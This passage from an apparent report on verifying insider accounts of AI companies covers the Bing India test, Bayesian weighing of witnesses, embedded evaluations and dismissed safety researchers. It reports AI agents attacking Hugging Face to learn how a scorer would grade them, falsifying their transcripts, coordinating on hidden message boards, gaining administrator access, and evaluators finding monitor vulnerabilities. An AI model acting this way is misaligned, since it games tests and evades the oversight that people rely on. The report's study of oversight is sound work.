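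Documents can also be forged, selectively quoted or superseded by a later version. Someone who receives a copy should ask for the messages before and after it, and find out whether the former employee could lawfully keep it. The lack of a document may mean little if the company settled the matter by phone.

### Independent witnesses

Corroboration is evidence that supports an account without depending on the person who gave it. A second witness provides it if they would have known the same thing had the first never spoken.

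The best independent evidence for the India test came from a user there. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that the user had encountered Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney and behaved strangely, months before the company launched it. The article appeared over a year before Kokotajlo's account, so his account could not have influenced it. The article supports his claims that there was a test and that the chatbot was acting strangely. But the user could not have known which model was producing the answers or whether a safety board had met.

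A Microsoft spokesperson had also told Semafor in February 2023 that the company began testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This confirms the location but complicates the rest of the account, because Microsoft had evidently been testing chatbots in India for two years by the time of the disputed trial. An employee who heard about "the India test", or the spokesperson who denied the story, might have been thinking of a different test.

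Other insiders eventually supported Kokotajlo. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, learned of the deployment informally after a board meeting in December 2022. That was well before the "right to warn" campaign could have given anyone a reason to exaggerate, but she had only heard about it from an employee. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". He and Kokotajlo later signed the same open letter, so a challenger should ask whether they had learned about the India deployment separately or from the same colleague.

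The accounts also differ on who knew in advance. Kokotajlo said that the safety board found out from reports of Bing's behaviour. According to Madhyamam Online, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. If so, someone at OpenAI knew beforehand. Both accounts could be true if a few employees discussed the plan and never told the board. This discrepancy is worth raising with each witness separately, before they discuss it with each other.

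Agreement between published reports is even easier to overcount. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, citing Kahn's article on OpenAI's 20% computing pledge. A challenger who cited both the paper and the article would still be relying only on Kahn's six anonymous sources. Similarly, citing Madhyamam Online alongside the New Yorker adds only the company's confirmation.

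### Reproducing the behaviour

Some accounts need very little trust because anyone can test them. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, warned regulators and the company's board about offensive and harmful images from its Copilot image generator. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft thanked him for "studying and testing" its technology but recommended that he use its internal reporting channels. An outsider could check his account by typing similar requests into the public tool.

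The India test can't be checked as easily. Microsoft replaced the chatbot long ago, and even an exact copy would not show when a review took place. If users saved their conversations, an expert might compare them with GPT-4's known style and abilities, but Microsoft could have modified the model enough to make the comparison unreliable.

An outsider may also fail to reproduce behaviour that a former employee described accurately. The company may have fixed the problem since the employee left, or the fault may appear only once in a thousand attempts, in which case testing ten prompts reveals little. An outsider who does reproduce the behaviour has confirmed the fault, but still needs the former employee to say whether the company knew about it before release.

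### The company's reply

Challengers should put the allegation to the company as questions that are hard to answer vaguely. For India, they could ask for the date GPT-4 first answered a Bing user there and the date the Deployment Safety Board approved it. If the company gives only one date, they would know to ask about the other.

Shaw's denial was wrong, although it was unusually specific, which normally counts in a company's favour. A spokesperson who says that a test used no OpenAI models takes a bigger risk than one who says that the company takes safety seriously. Shaw may have relied on a colleague who misremembered, or he may have confused the 2022 trial with an earlier one. The public accounts don't show that he knew the denial was false when he made it.

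The reversal also makes the rest of Microsoft's reply less reassuring. Shaw had linked the review of GPT-4 to what he described as the model's first release, in early 2023. Microsoft then confirmed that it had used the model in India earlier, so the review answers Kokotajlo's complaint only if it took place before the Indian trial. OpenAI shared the board with Microsoft and could have clarified this, but its statement in the original story was about its general record and did not mention India.

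A company's silence is weaker evidence than people tend to assume, because companies decline to comment on false stories as well as true ones, often on a lawyer's advice. An admission is usually strong evidence, but only of what the company admits. Microsoft's confirmation should settle whether GPT-4 was in Bing in India, but Campbell's testimony is still needed as evidence that the review was missing.

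### The speaker's interests

Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity for the chance to speak, which is evidence that he believed his account, but it doesn't make his colleague's information about India any more accurate. OpenAI had also dropped its threat to the equity before he spoke, so he may still have had a financial interest in the company doing well.

Kokotajlo was also campaigning for regulation, and he told the New York Times that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Someone with those views may notice a skipped review that others would overlook, but may also read too much into it.

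A former employee's new employer is also worth checking. AIWI reports that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed the open letter with Kokotajlo, now work at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Whether this matters depends on when they began talking to Anthropic, because a job can't have influenced what they said before they had any prospect of it. People whom a company has dismissed may hold a grudge, but the events they describe may have caused it.

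Campbell appeared as a witness for Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI. Her remark that the model posed no great risk did not help his side much, which makes the rest of her testimony somewhat more believable. Because of that remark, a challenger can use her testimony to support the claim that Microsoft bypassed a safety procedure, but not the claim that the test put Indian users in serious danger.

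Judging a witness's interests too early is a mistake because almost everyone with inside knowledge has a stake of some kind. A challenger who rejected every witness with equity, a new job or strong opinions would have hardly anyone left, and would still be listening to the company, whose financial interest is much larger. A witness's interests are most useful for deciding how much corroboration to look for.

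### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why independence matters. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for the India test.

Suppose a challenger thinks there is a 20% chance that a company skipped a required review. The odds are the probability that the company skipped it divided by the probability that it didn't, or 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the company had skipped the review than if it hadn't.

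| Evidence | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| First-hand account | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Second witness repeating the same source | 1.2 | 1.8 | about 64% |
| Independent record | 10 | 18 | about 95% |

The second witness adds only four percentage points because they would probably repeat the story whether or not it was true. The factor is still slightly above 1 because the witness knows the source and seems to find the source credible. If the challenger wrongly treated this witness as independent and used a factor of 6 again, the odds would rise to 9 and the probability to 90%, even though the challenger had learned very little more.

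The result also depends on the starting estimate. If it were 5% instead of 20%, the same three pieces of evidence would bring the probability to about 79%. So someone who thinks the company almost never skips reviews can reasonably want more evidence than someone who has seen it happen before.

A denial can go into the same calculation. If a company that had skipped the review would deny it 80% of the time, and an innocent company would always deny it, a denial multiplies the odds of a skipped review by 0.8. Coming after the second witness, it would lower the probability only slightly, from about 64% to 59%, because most companies would deny the charge whether or not it was true.

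Choosing the factors is the hardest part, and each factor applies only to a particular claim. The Indian user's encounter with Sydney might deserve a factor of 10 for the claim that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India, but its factor is close to 1 for the claim that the safety board had not approved the test. A challenger who multiplied by 10 in both cases would overstate the support for the second claim.

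### Why many signatures may add little

The Right to Warn letter came out on the same day as Kokotajlo's account, but it did not mention India, so its thirteen signatories were not confirming his story. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed it, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. He signed because he thought employees should be free to report concerns.

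Few of the named signatories could have known about the test first-hand. Nanda and Ramana Kumar had worked at Google DeepMind, and according to AIWI, Ziegler left OpenAI in 2021, the year before the test. That leaves Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. The six anonymous signatories had all worked at OpenAI, but readers don't know when or in what jobs.

Even when a letter makes a factual allegation, its signatories may all have heard it from one person. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that twelve people repeat the first witness's story and the challenger gives each of them a factor of 1.2. Together they would multiply the odds by almost 9 and raise the probability from 60% to about 93%. But multiplying the factors assumes that each repetition adds new evidence. If all twelve heard the story at the same lunch, the challenger should give the whole group a factor of little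 more than 1.2.

Pressure can also inflate the number of people who sign a statement. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign, later said there was pressure to sign. As thezvi argues, if employees expected to suffer for refusing, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many agreed with the letter.

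Signatures on a letter are still useful for finding witnesses. A journalist could ask each signatory what they saw, when they saw it and who else was there. If two people from different teams independently gave the same start date, that would be stronger evidence than ten more signatures.

### When the reader cannot judge the technical content

Most of these checks require the challenger to understand what the former employee is saying. A legislator or reporter who doesn't know how companies test language models may be unable to tell a serious flaw from a routine compromise. They then tend to judge the claim by the speaker's job title, confidence or clarity, which favours famous scientists and polished spokespeople over the engineer who ran the test.

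An expert's lack of technical knowledge gives companies an easy line of attack. At the Musk trial, a lawyer for Microsoft challenged David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about AI to assess what a nonprofit's board should do. His reply was reasonable, but it would have been much weaker if he had been judging whether a model was dangerous.

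Challengers can reduce the problem by separating questions that need technical judgment from those that don't. Anyone can compare the date of a launch with the date of an approval. Deciding whether the chatbot in India counted as "GPT-4" may take an expert, because Microsoft could have modified an early version and given it another name. Evaluating Campbell's opinion that the model posed no great risk also takes expertise. Outsiders who accept it because she worked on safety are trusting her credentials, as they would be if she had called the model dangerous.

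For technical questions, a challenger can show the account, with the former employee's name removed, to an independent specialist and ask what else should be true if it is accurate. The specialist might say that a model of that kind would have left a particular log, or that the failure described is common and harmless. It helps to ask more than one specialist, since they disagree and many have worked, or hope to work, for the companies concerned.

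### Services that put insiders in touch with experts

Insiders can also find it hard to check their concerns. An engineer may notice something worrying in one part of a system and not know whether another team has already dealt with it. Asking colleagues could attract attention, and asking an outside expert could mean revealing confidential information.

AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people in this position. An insider can submit a question anonymously. The service helps them phrase it without confidential details, then looks for independent experts to answer it. Without naming the company, model or country, someone at OpenAI in 2022 might have asked, "How serious is it if a company tests a new language model on the public before its safety review?"

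The expert's answer can help the insider decide whether to report something and how to explain it. But an expert who says that skipping a review would be serious has not confirmed that anyone skipped one, so a challenger shouldn't treat the opinion as corroboration of the insider's account. Removing details also makes the answer less precise. An expert might worry much less about a small trial of a weak model than about a national launch of a strong one, and the insider may be unable to say which it was. Even with details removed, the company may guess who asked the question if it is unusual enough.

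Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology and other fields, addresses the shortage of independent witnesses more directly. People can leave information in an encrypted digital safe and choose to keep that information sealed until someone else raises a similar concern. This lets several employees come forward together. In a case like the India test, Psst might connect someone at Microsoft who knew when the test began with someone at OpenAI who knew when the board first discussed it.

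A match still needs checking, because both people may have heard the story from the same colleague. The organisation would have to ask each of them how they knew before introducing them, since each could influence what the other remembers once they have talked. Outsiders will also find it hard to measure how well either service works, because there is no public record when an insider gets a reassuring answer or settles a problem quietly.

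### Interviews and whistleblowers as verification

Researchers have also considered using staff to check whether countries comply with AI rules. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for international agreements on the development and deployment of large AI systems. Three rely on technology in or around AI chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel and national intelligence. Miles Brundage, who led the readiness team at OpenAI on which Campbell worked, co-wrote the paper.

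They see whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, because they have precedents and need no new hardware. The programmes they have in mind would encourage narrow, non-public reports, which are quite different from an employee's disclosures to a newspaper. Interviews also have precedents, and could reveal a violation through inconsistencies between people's accounts. They say better lie detection might also help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

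Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes and interviews unclear. The programmes depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie. This suggests that staff are more likely to expose some violations than others. A public test in India would have involved people at Microsoft and probably at OpenAI, and a director heard about it within months. A small team that trained a model secretly, and whose members trusted one another, might keep quiet for much longer.

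The paper draws on existing literature, original analysis and interviews with 18 experts. It doesn't report a trial in which investigators hid a violation and measured how often whistleblowers or interviewers found it, so it can't supply a factor for the Bayesian calculation.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, and argue that each could verify compliance alone if fully implemented. That seems optimistic for the layers that rely on staff. Employees who fear losing their jobs may avoid the whistleblower programme and also give evasive answers in interviews, so both methods would fail for the same reason. An interview and a power meter in a data centre are much less likely to fail together. Similarly, a challenger who already has accounts from two former employees on the same team would gain more from one dated log than from a third colleague's account.

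## Working with independent evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators working inside a company can sometimes get the dated logs that would confirm or refute a former employee's account. But they have to know a log exists before they can ask for it, and the company usually has some control over how much of it they can publish.

### How an embedded evaluation works

Before an embedded evaluation begins, the developer and the evaluator agree on which questions to investigate, what the evaluator may see and what it may publish. The evaluator's staff then usually work in the developer's offices, often on its computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of evidence, each of which can expose mistakes in the other two: the company's systems, its documents and its staff. For example, an evaluator might attack a monitor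 to see what it misses, read the company's estimate of how much the monitor catches, and ask the people who run it what happens to the alerts.

METR did the first embedded evaluation of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so someone testing the model from outside would almost certainly have missed it.

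Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. But even with full access, a new employee spends weeks asking colleagues where things are, and evaluators may have only days. Staff can tell them which records exist, what a dataset leaves out, and whether people follow the written procedure. However, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see.

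Before the evaluation starts, former insiders can suggest which kinds of logs and which teams the access agreement should cover, if their confidentiality agreements allow it. This is particularly useful when the developer wants to fix the scope in advance, because the evaluator may not be able to ask for more access later.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack in July and August 2026, and the investigation almost ended with far less evidence than it eventually used. Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI's staff to compile datasets. OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days at the end of July. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200 others. A full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day.

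On a second visit in early August, the researchers tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. The sample was small, but OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

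OpenAI then invited the researchers back for two more days and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them and found a likely author for six more. They learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts. If they had published after the first visit, as they and OpenAI originally planned, they would have left the falsification out of their report.

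Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the team in some depth. They explained how OpenAI had built the datasets, and some offered background the team might not have thought to look for. Several said the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. An investigator could follow up both remarks in the training records, but this investigation did not cover training.

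### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from its final week. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

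OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the 91-page report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It let the evaluators quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. The evaluators wrote on the cover that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

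Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stood by their findings. Readers can consider these admissions, but they can't tell which passages would have been harsher without OpenAI's comments.

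### What the investigation established

An outsider's judgment of how complete OpenAI's evidence was may be the most valuable thing the investigation produced, and OpenAI's own report could not include one. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident, according to The Indian Express. The evaluators also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find out how an automated scorer would grade them, more than to steal the answers. They searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

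OpenAI based its report partly on the evaluators' work, so a challenger should not count the two reports as independent sources for a figure that appears in both.

The evaluators could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not test how the model would have behaved under slightly different conditions. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted such investigations to cover this, and had acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

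The date limit also made the evidence harder to check. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, according to the company, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held the board, but the investigation did not cover those events. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out without the later transcripts.

OpenAI claimed that its production guardrails would have detected the activity. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it was testing the models' hacking skills. The evaluators wrote in a footnote that these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but that assessing this was outside their scope. Their informed opinion supports part of OpenAI's claim, but they did not test the claim.

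### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read, so the evaluators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rated the examples they found and wrote summaries. The evaluators checked what they could, but the summaries alone came to well over a thousand pages, and they did not have time to read much of the analysis from several searches.

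The AI agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description.

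GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, supplying about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of deception in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught it. Using another developer's model for some of the searches might have reduced this risk, although any model can misread a long transcript.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message counts and quoted passages are more reliable, because software can count messages and the researchers could check quotes against the transcript. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack is less certain because it depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications. The researchers found no agent that warned a human, but this result is even less certain, because one missed example would overturn it.

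### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood were also reviewing OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters in October that each group sent one researcher for a pilot from July 21 to August 11. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

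The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, more than two months after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed a trivial technical detail or the most worrying finding. The evaluators said the pilot was never intended to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which summarises a CNBC report. They expected future evaluations to be more open.

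OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review also covered the system only as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the pilot. The review shows that the monitoring had gaps in July, but not how serious they were or whether any remained in October.

The pilot helped OpenAI learn about faults that its own staff had missed. Outside challengers gained little beyond better questions. They could ask when OpenAI fixed each vulnerability, who tested the fix, and whether there were others that OpenAI did not count as affecting production safeguards. A former member of the monitoring team might know which change records would contain the answers.

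### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About a week before October 8, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was also trying to get several companies to preserve their ability to monitor AI systems' reasoning. Wang had publicly supported a petition asking the US government to pace AI development.

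Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. He said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details or other reasons and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied the accusation and called the stated reason a pretext.

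Korbak believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni thought the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also wanted written rules on how employees could work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter,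 Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing that information, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. In a memo to staff, one of OpenAI's research leaders "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

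In its statements, OpenAI did not identify the information, its recipients or the further misconduct. It may have had legal or privacy reasons for saying so little about people whose names were already public, but a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could give an equally vague explanation.

Both accounts could be partly right. Korbak had to give METR information that OpenAI kept from the public, so he could have gone beyond the agreed scope without meaning to leak anything. The letter's description of Balesni's precautions confirms that he shared some material, but not that he had permission or removed enough. OpenAI may have had a motive to retaliate, because all three were outspoken about safety. Their outspokenness is weak evidence of retaliation, though, because people who work with outside safety groups are more likely both to be outspoken and to break rules about sharing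 information.

The best evidence would be the messages, the agreement on what METR could see, and the findings of OpenAI's investigation. METR presumably has its side of any correspondence with Korbak, but its confidentiality terms may prevent it from publishing that.

The dismissals could make evaluations harder even if OpenAI was justified. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. His account is secondhand, but if employees see the main contact for an investigation lose his job over how he talked to the investigators, they have good reason to say less. American whistleblower laws would offer little reassurance, since they generally don't protect reports to a private evaluator.

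### The earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had also spent time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

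Aschenbrenner later said that he had raised security concerns with the board, and that before he was fired a company lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and his loyalty to OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* describes a dispute over a document he had shared, which mentioned a planning timeline. He replied that the timeline was already public, because months earlier OpenAI had published its aim of solving alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) within four years.

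In both cases OpenAI cited confidentiality, while the researchers said the real reason was their safety work. But Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him exactly what it accused him of, so outsiders could compare the accusation with what the company had published. They could not fully settle the matter without the document he shared, which might have contained other confidential material. Korbak's account gives outsiders nothing comparable to check. As thezvi notes, being specific about Aschenbrenner made OpenAI look worse, which may be one reason it said less in 2026.

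The earlier case makes the suspicion of a pretext somewhat more credible, but it can't show what happened in the later one. Korbak's role also raises a problem that Aschenbrenner's did not, because OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to the outsiders. Evaluators therefore have to consider whether the people a company asks to help them can safely do so.

### From promises to contracts

Developers made their main promises about outside evaluators shortly before these dismissals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish key findings without its editorial control. On September 12, Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI access similar to an employee's. At the end of the month, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.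 According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't say how evaluators should work or what they may publish. Negotiations over those details soon became difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on October 5. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

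Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

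This would be an improvement on some earlier terms. METR (2026) disclosed that its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results. Security staff might need to check a post for dangerous details, but it is harder to see why a communications team should be able to block one.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can talk with staff. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps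 in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The contracts therefore went ahead, and METR kept the access that Korbak and Balesni had feared it would lose. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the contracts fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. This seems right for now, since OpenAI decides what access each project needs, and an employee would not normally be limited to what one project needs. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says more embedded engagements will follow in the longer term.

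Apollo published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and produce two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its findings.

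| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot | Apollo's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' time | Three people, six days | Two people, three weeks | Six people, four months |
| Public result | 91-page report | Broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
| Redactions | Report notes those important to its conclusions | Evaluators can't disclose them | Apollo can explain their effect |
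| Staff contact | Nine researchers in some depth | Some technical staff | Publishing what staff say requires OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

The rule on staff conversations has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. Under the rule, an employee who can point to a record is much more useful than one who can only describe what happened, since Apollo can publish what it finds in the record. Asking OpenAI to confirm a remark could reveal who made it, especially if only two or three people knew the information. After the October dismissals, evaluators should probably look for a record first and ask for confirmation only if they can't find one.

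The agreements meet some of the three researchers' requests, but Apollo's published terms cover what the evaluator may print, not what an employee may safely tell it. In its October replies, OpenAI endorsed open dialogue but did not set out the rules the letter had requested.

### Contract terms that would let evaluators report more

Evaluators should control what their reports say and have a date by which they can publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the developer allowed to correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined sensitive information. Without a deadline, repeated rounds of comments can delay a report until the company has replaced the system it describes. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator should be able to publish after removing anything on a list of secrets that both sides agreed on beforehand.

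Each redaction should be visibly marked, with a short explanation of the kind of information removed. The evaluator should also say whether the missing material changes the conclusions. It can do this only if it has seen the unredacted version, as METR (2025) had when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Evidence the evaluator never receives should be treated the same way. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give the evaluator a specific reason whenever they refuse a request for information, and the evaluator could publish a list of those refusals.

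The evaluator should choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager, company lawyer or escort. Interviewing people from several teams, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits, would also make it harder for managers to guess who said what. If several employees separately make a claim that OpenAI declines to confirm, the evaluator should be able to report that they made it, label it unconfirmed and leave out anything that would identify them.

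Staff contacts need written guidance on what they may share. The simplest rule would be that an employee can answer any question within the agreed scope, and that doing so in good faith is not misconduct. When contacts are unsure, they could ask a designated person outside their management line and keep a record of the answer. The rule should not excuse someone who hands over unrelated secrets or sends documents to a third party.

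If the company later accuses a contact of breaking the rules, it should put the accusation in writing, and a board committee should review it before any dismissal. The evaluator should be able to tell the committee what it received from the contact, and to say publicly that it lost access to the contact during the assessment. Under these terms, Korbak and the committee would have known which messages the dispute was about, though he might still have lost his job. The open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, also calls for protection from retaliation.

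The contract should also set out what happens when the company ignores a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior safety employee accountable for the response and sending unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. They think the most serious unresolved cases should go to a government agency as these assessments mature. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. For the monitoring pilot, this could have meant a date for each fix and a return visit to test it.

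With these terms, an evaluator could do much to settle OpenAI's guardrail claim. A staff contact would identify which version of the production system was running in July 2026 and where OpenAI keeps its settings. The evaluator would run the saved transcripts through that version and record which actions it flagged, and how early. OpenAI could redact the exact thresholds so that attackers couldn't use them. If OpenAI refused the test, the evaluator would report the refusal.

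### Leaks to rivals

Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Few organisations can do this work, so the same evaluators often deal with several competitors. They may overhear discussions outside their assignment or learn how engineers solve a problem, and they can't forget this when they move to the next company. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having the developer's employees observe embedded evaluators and preventing an evaluator from working inside two developers at once.

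A ban on simultaneous placements seems reasonable for individuals, but if a whole organisation such as METR could work with only one developer at a time, nobody could easily compare how different companies monitor their agents. Having the company observe evaluators is more of a problem, because an employee will not speak freely in front of an escort. The developer could supervise the evaluators when they use its systems and leave them alone for interviews, then check their notes for trade secrets before the notes leave the building. Someone who doesn't manage the interviewees would have to do the checking.

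Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries have used against similar risks, including locked review rooms, company-owned devices and limits on what inspectors can take away. They also suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival. But a long ban could make evaluators harder to recruit, because many technical jobs in their field are at AI developers.

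None of these precautions requires the company to control an evaluator's conclusions. The difficult cases are those in which the confidential information is also evidence. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Those details might help explain why the agents behaved as they did, but a competitor might also learn something from them. In such cases, the company could let a second evaluator read the removed passage under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether it supports the report's conclusions. Readers still wouldn't see the details, but they would no longer depend on a single evaluator's judgment.

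## Taking inside knowledge to regulators and legislators

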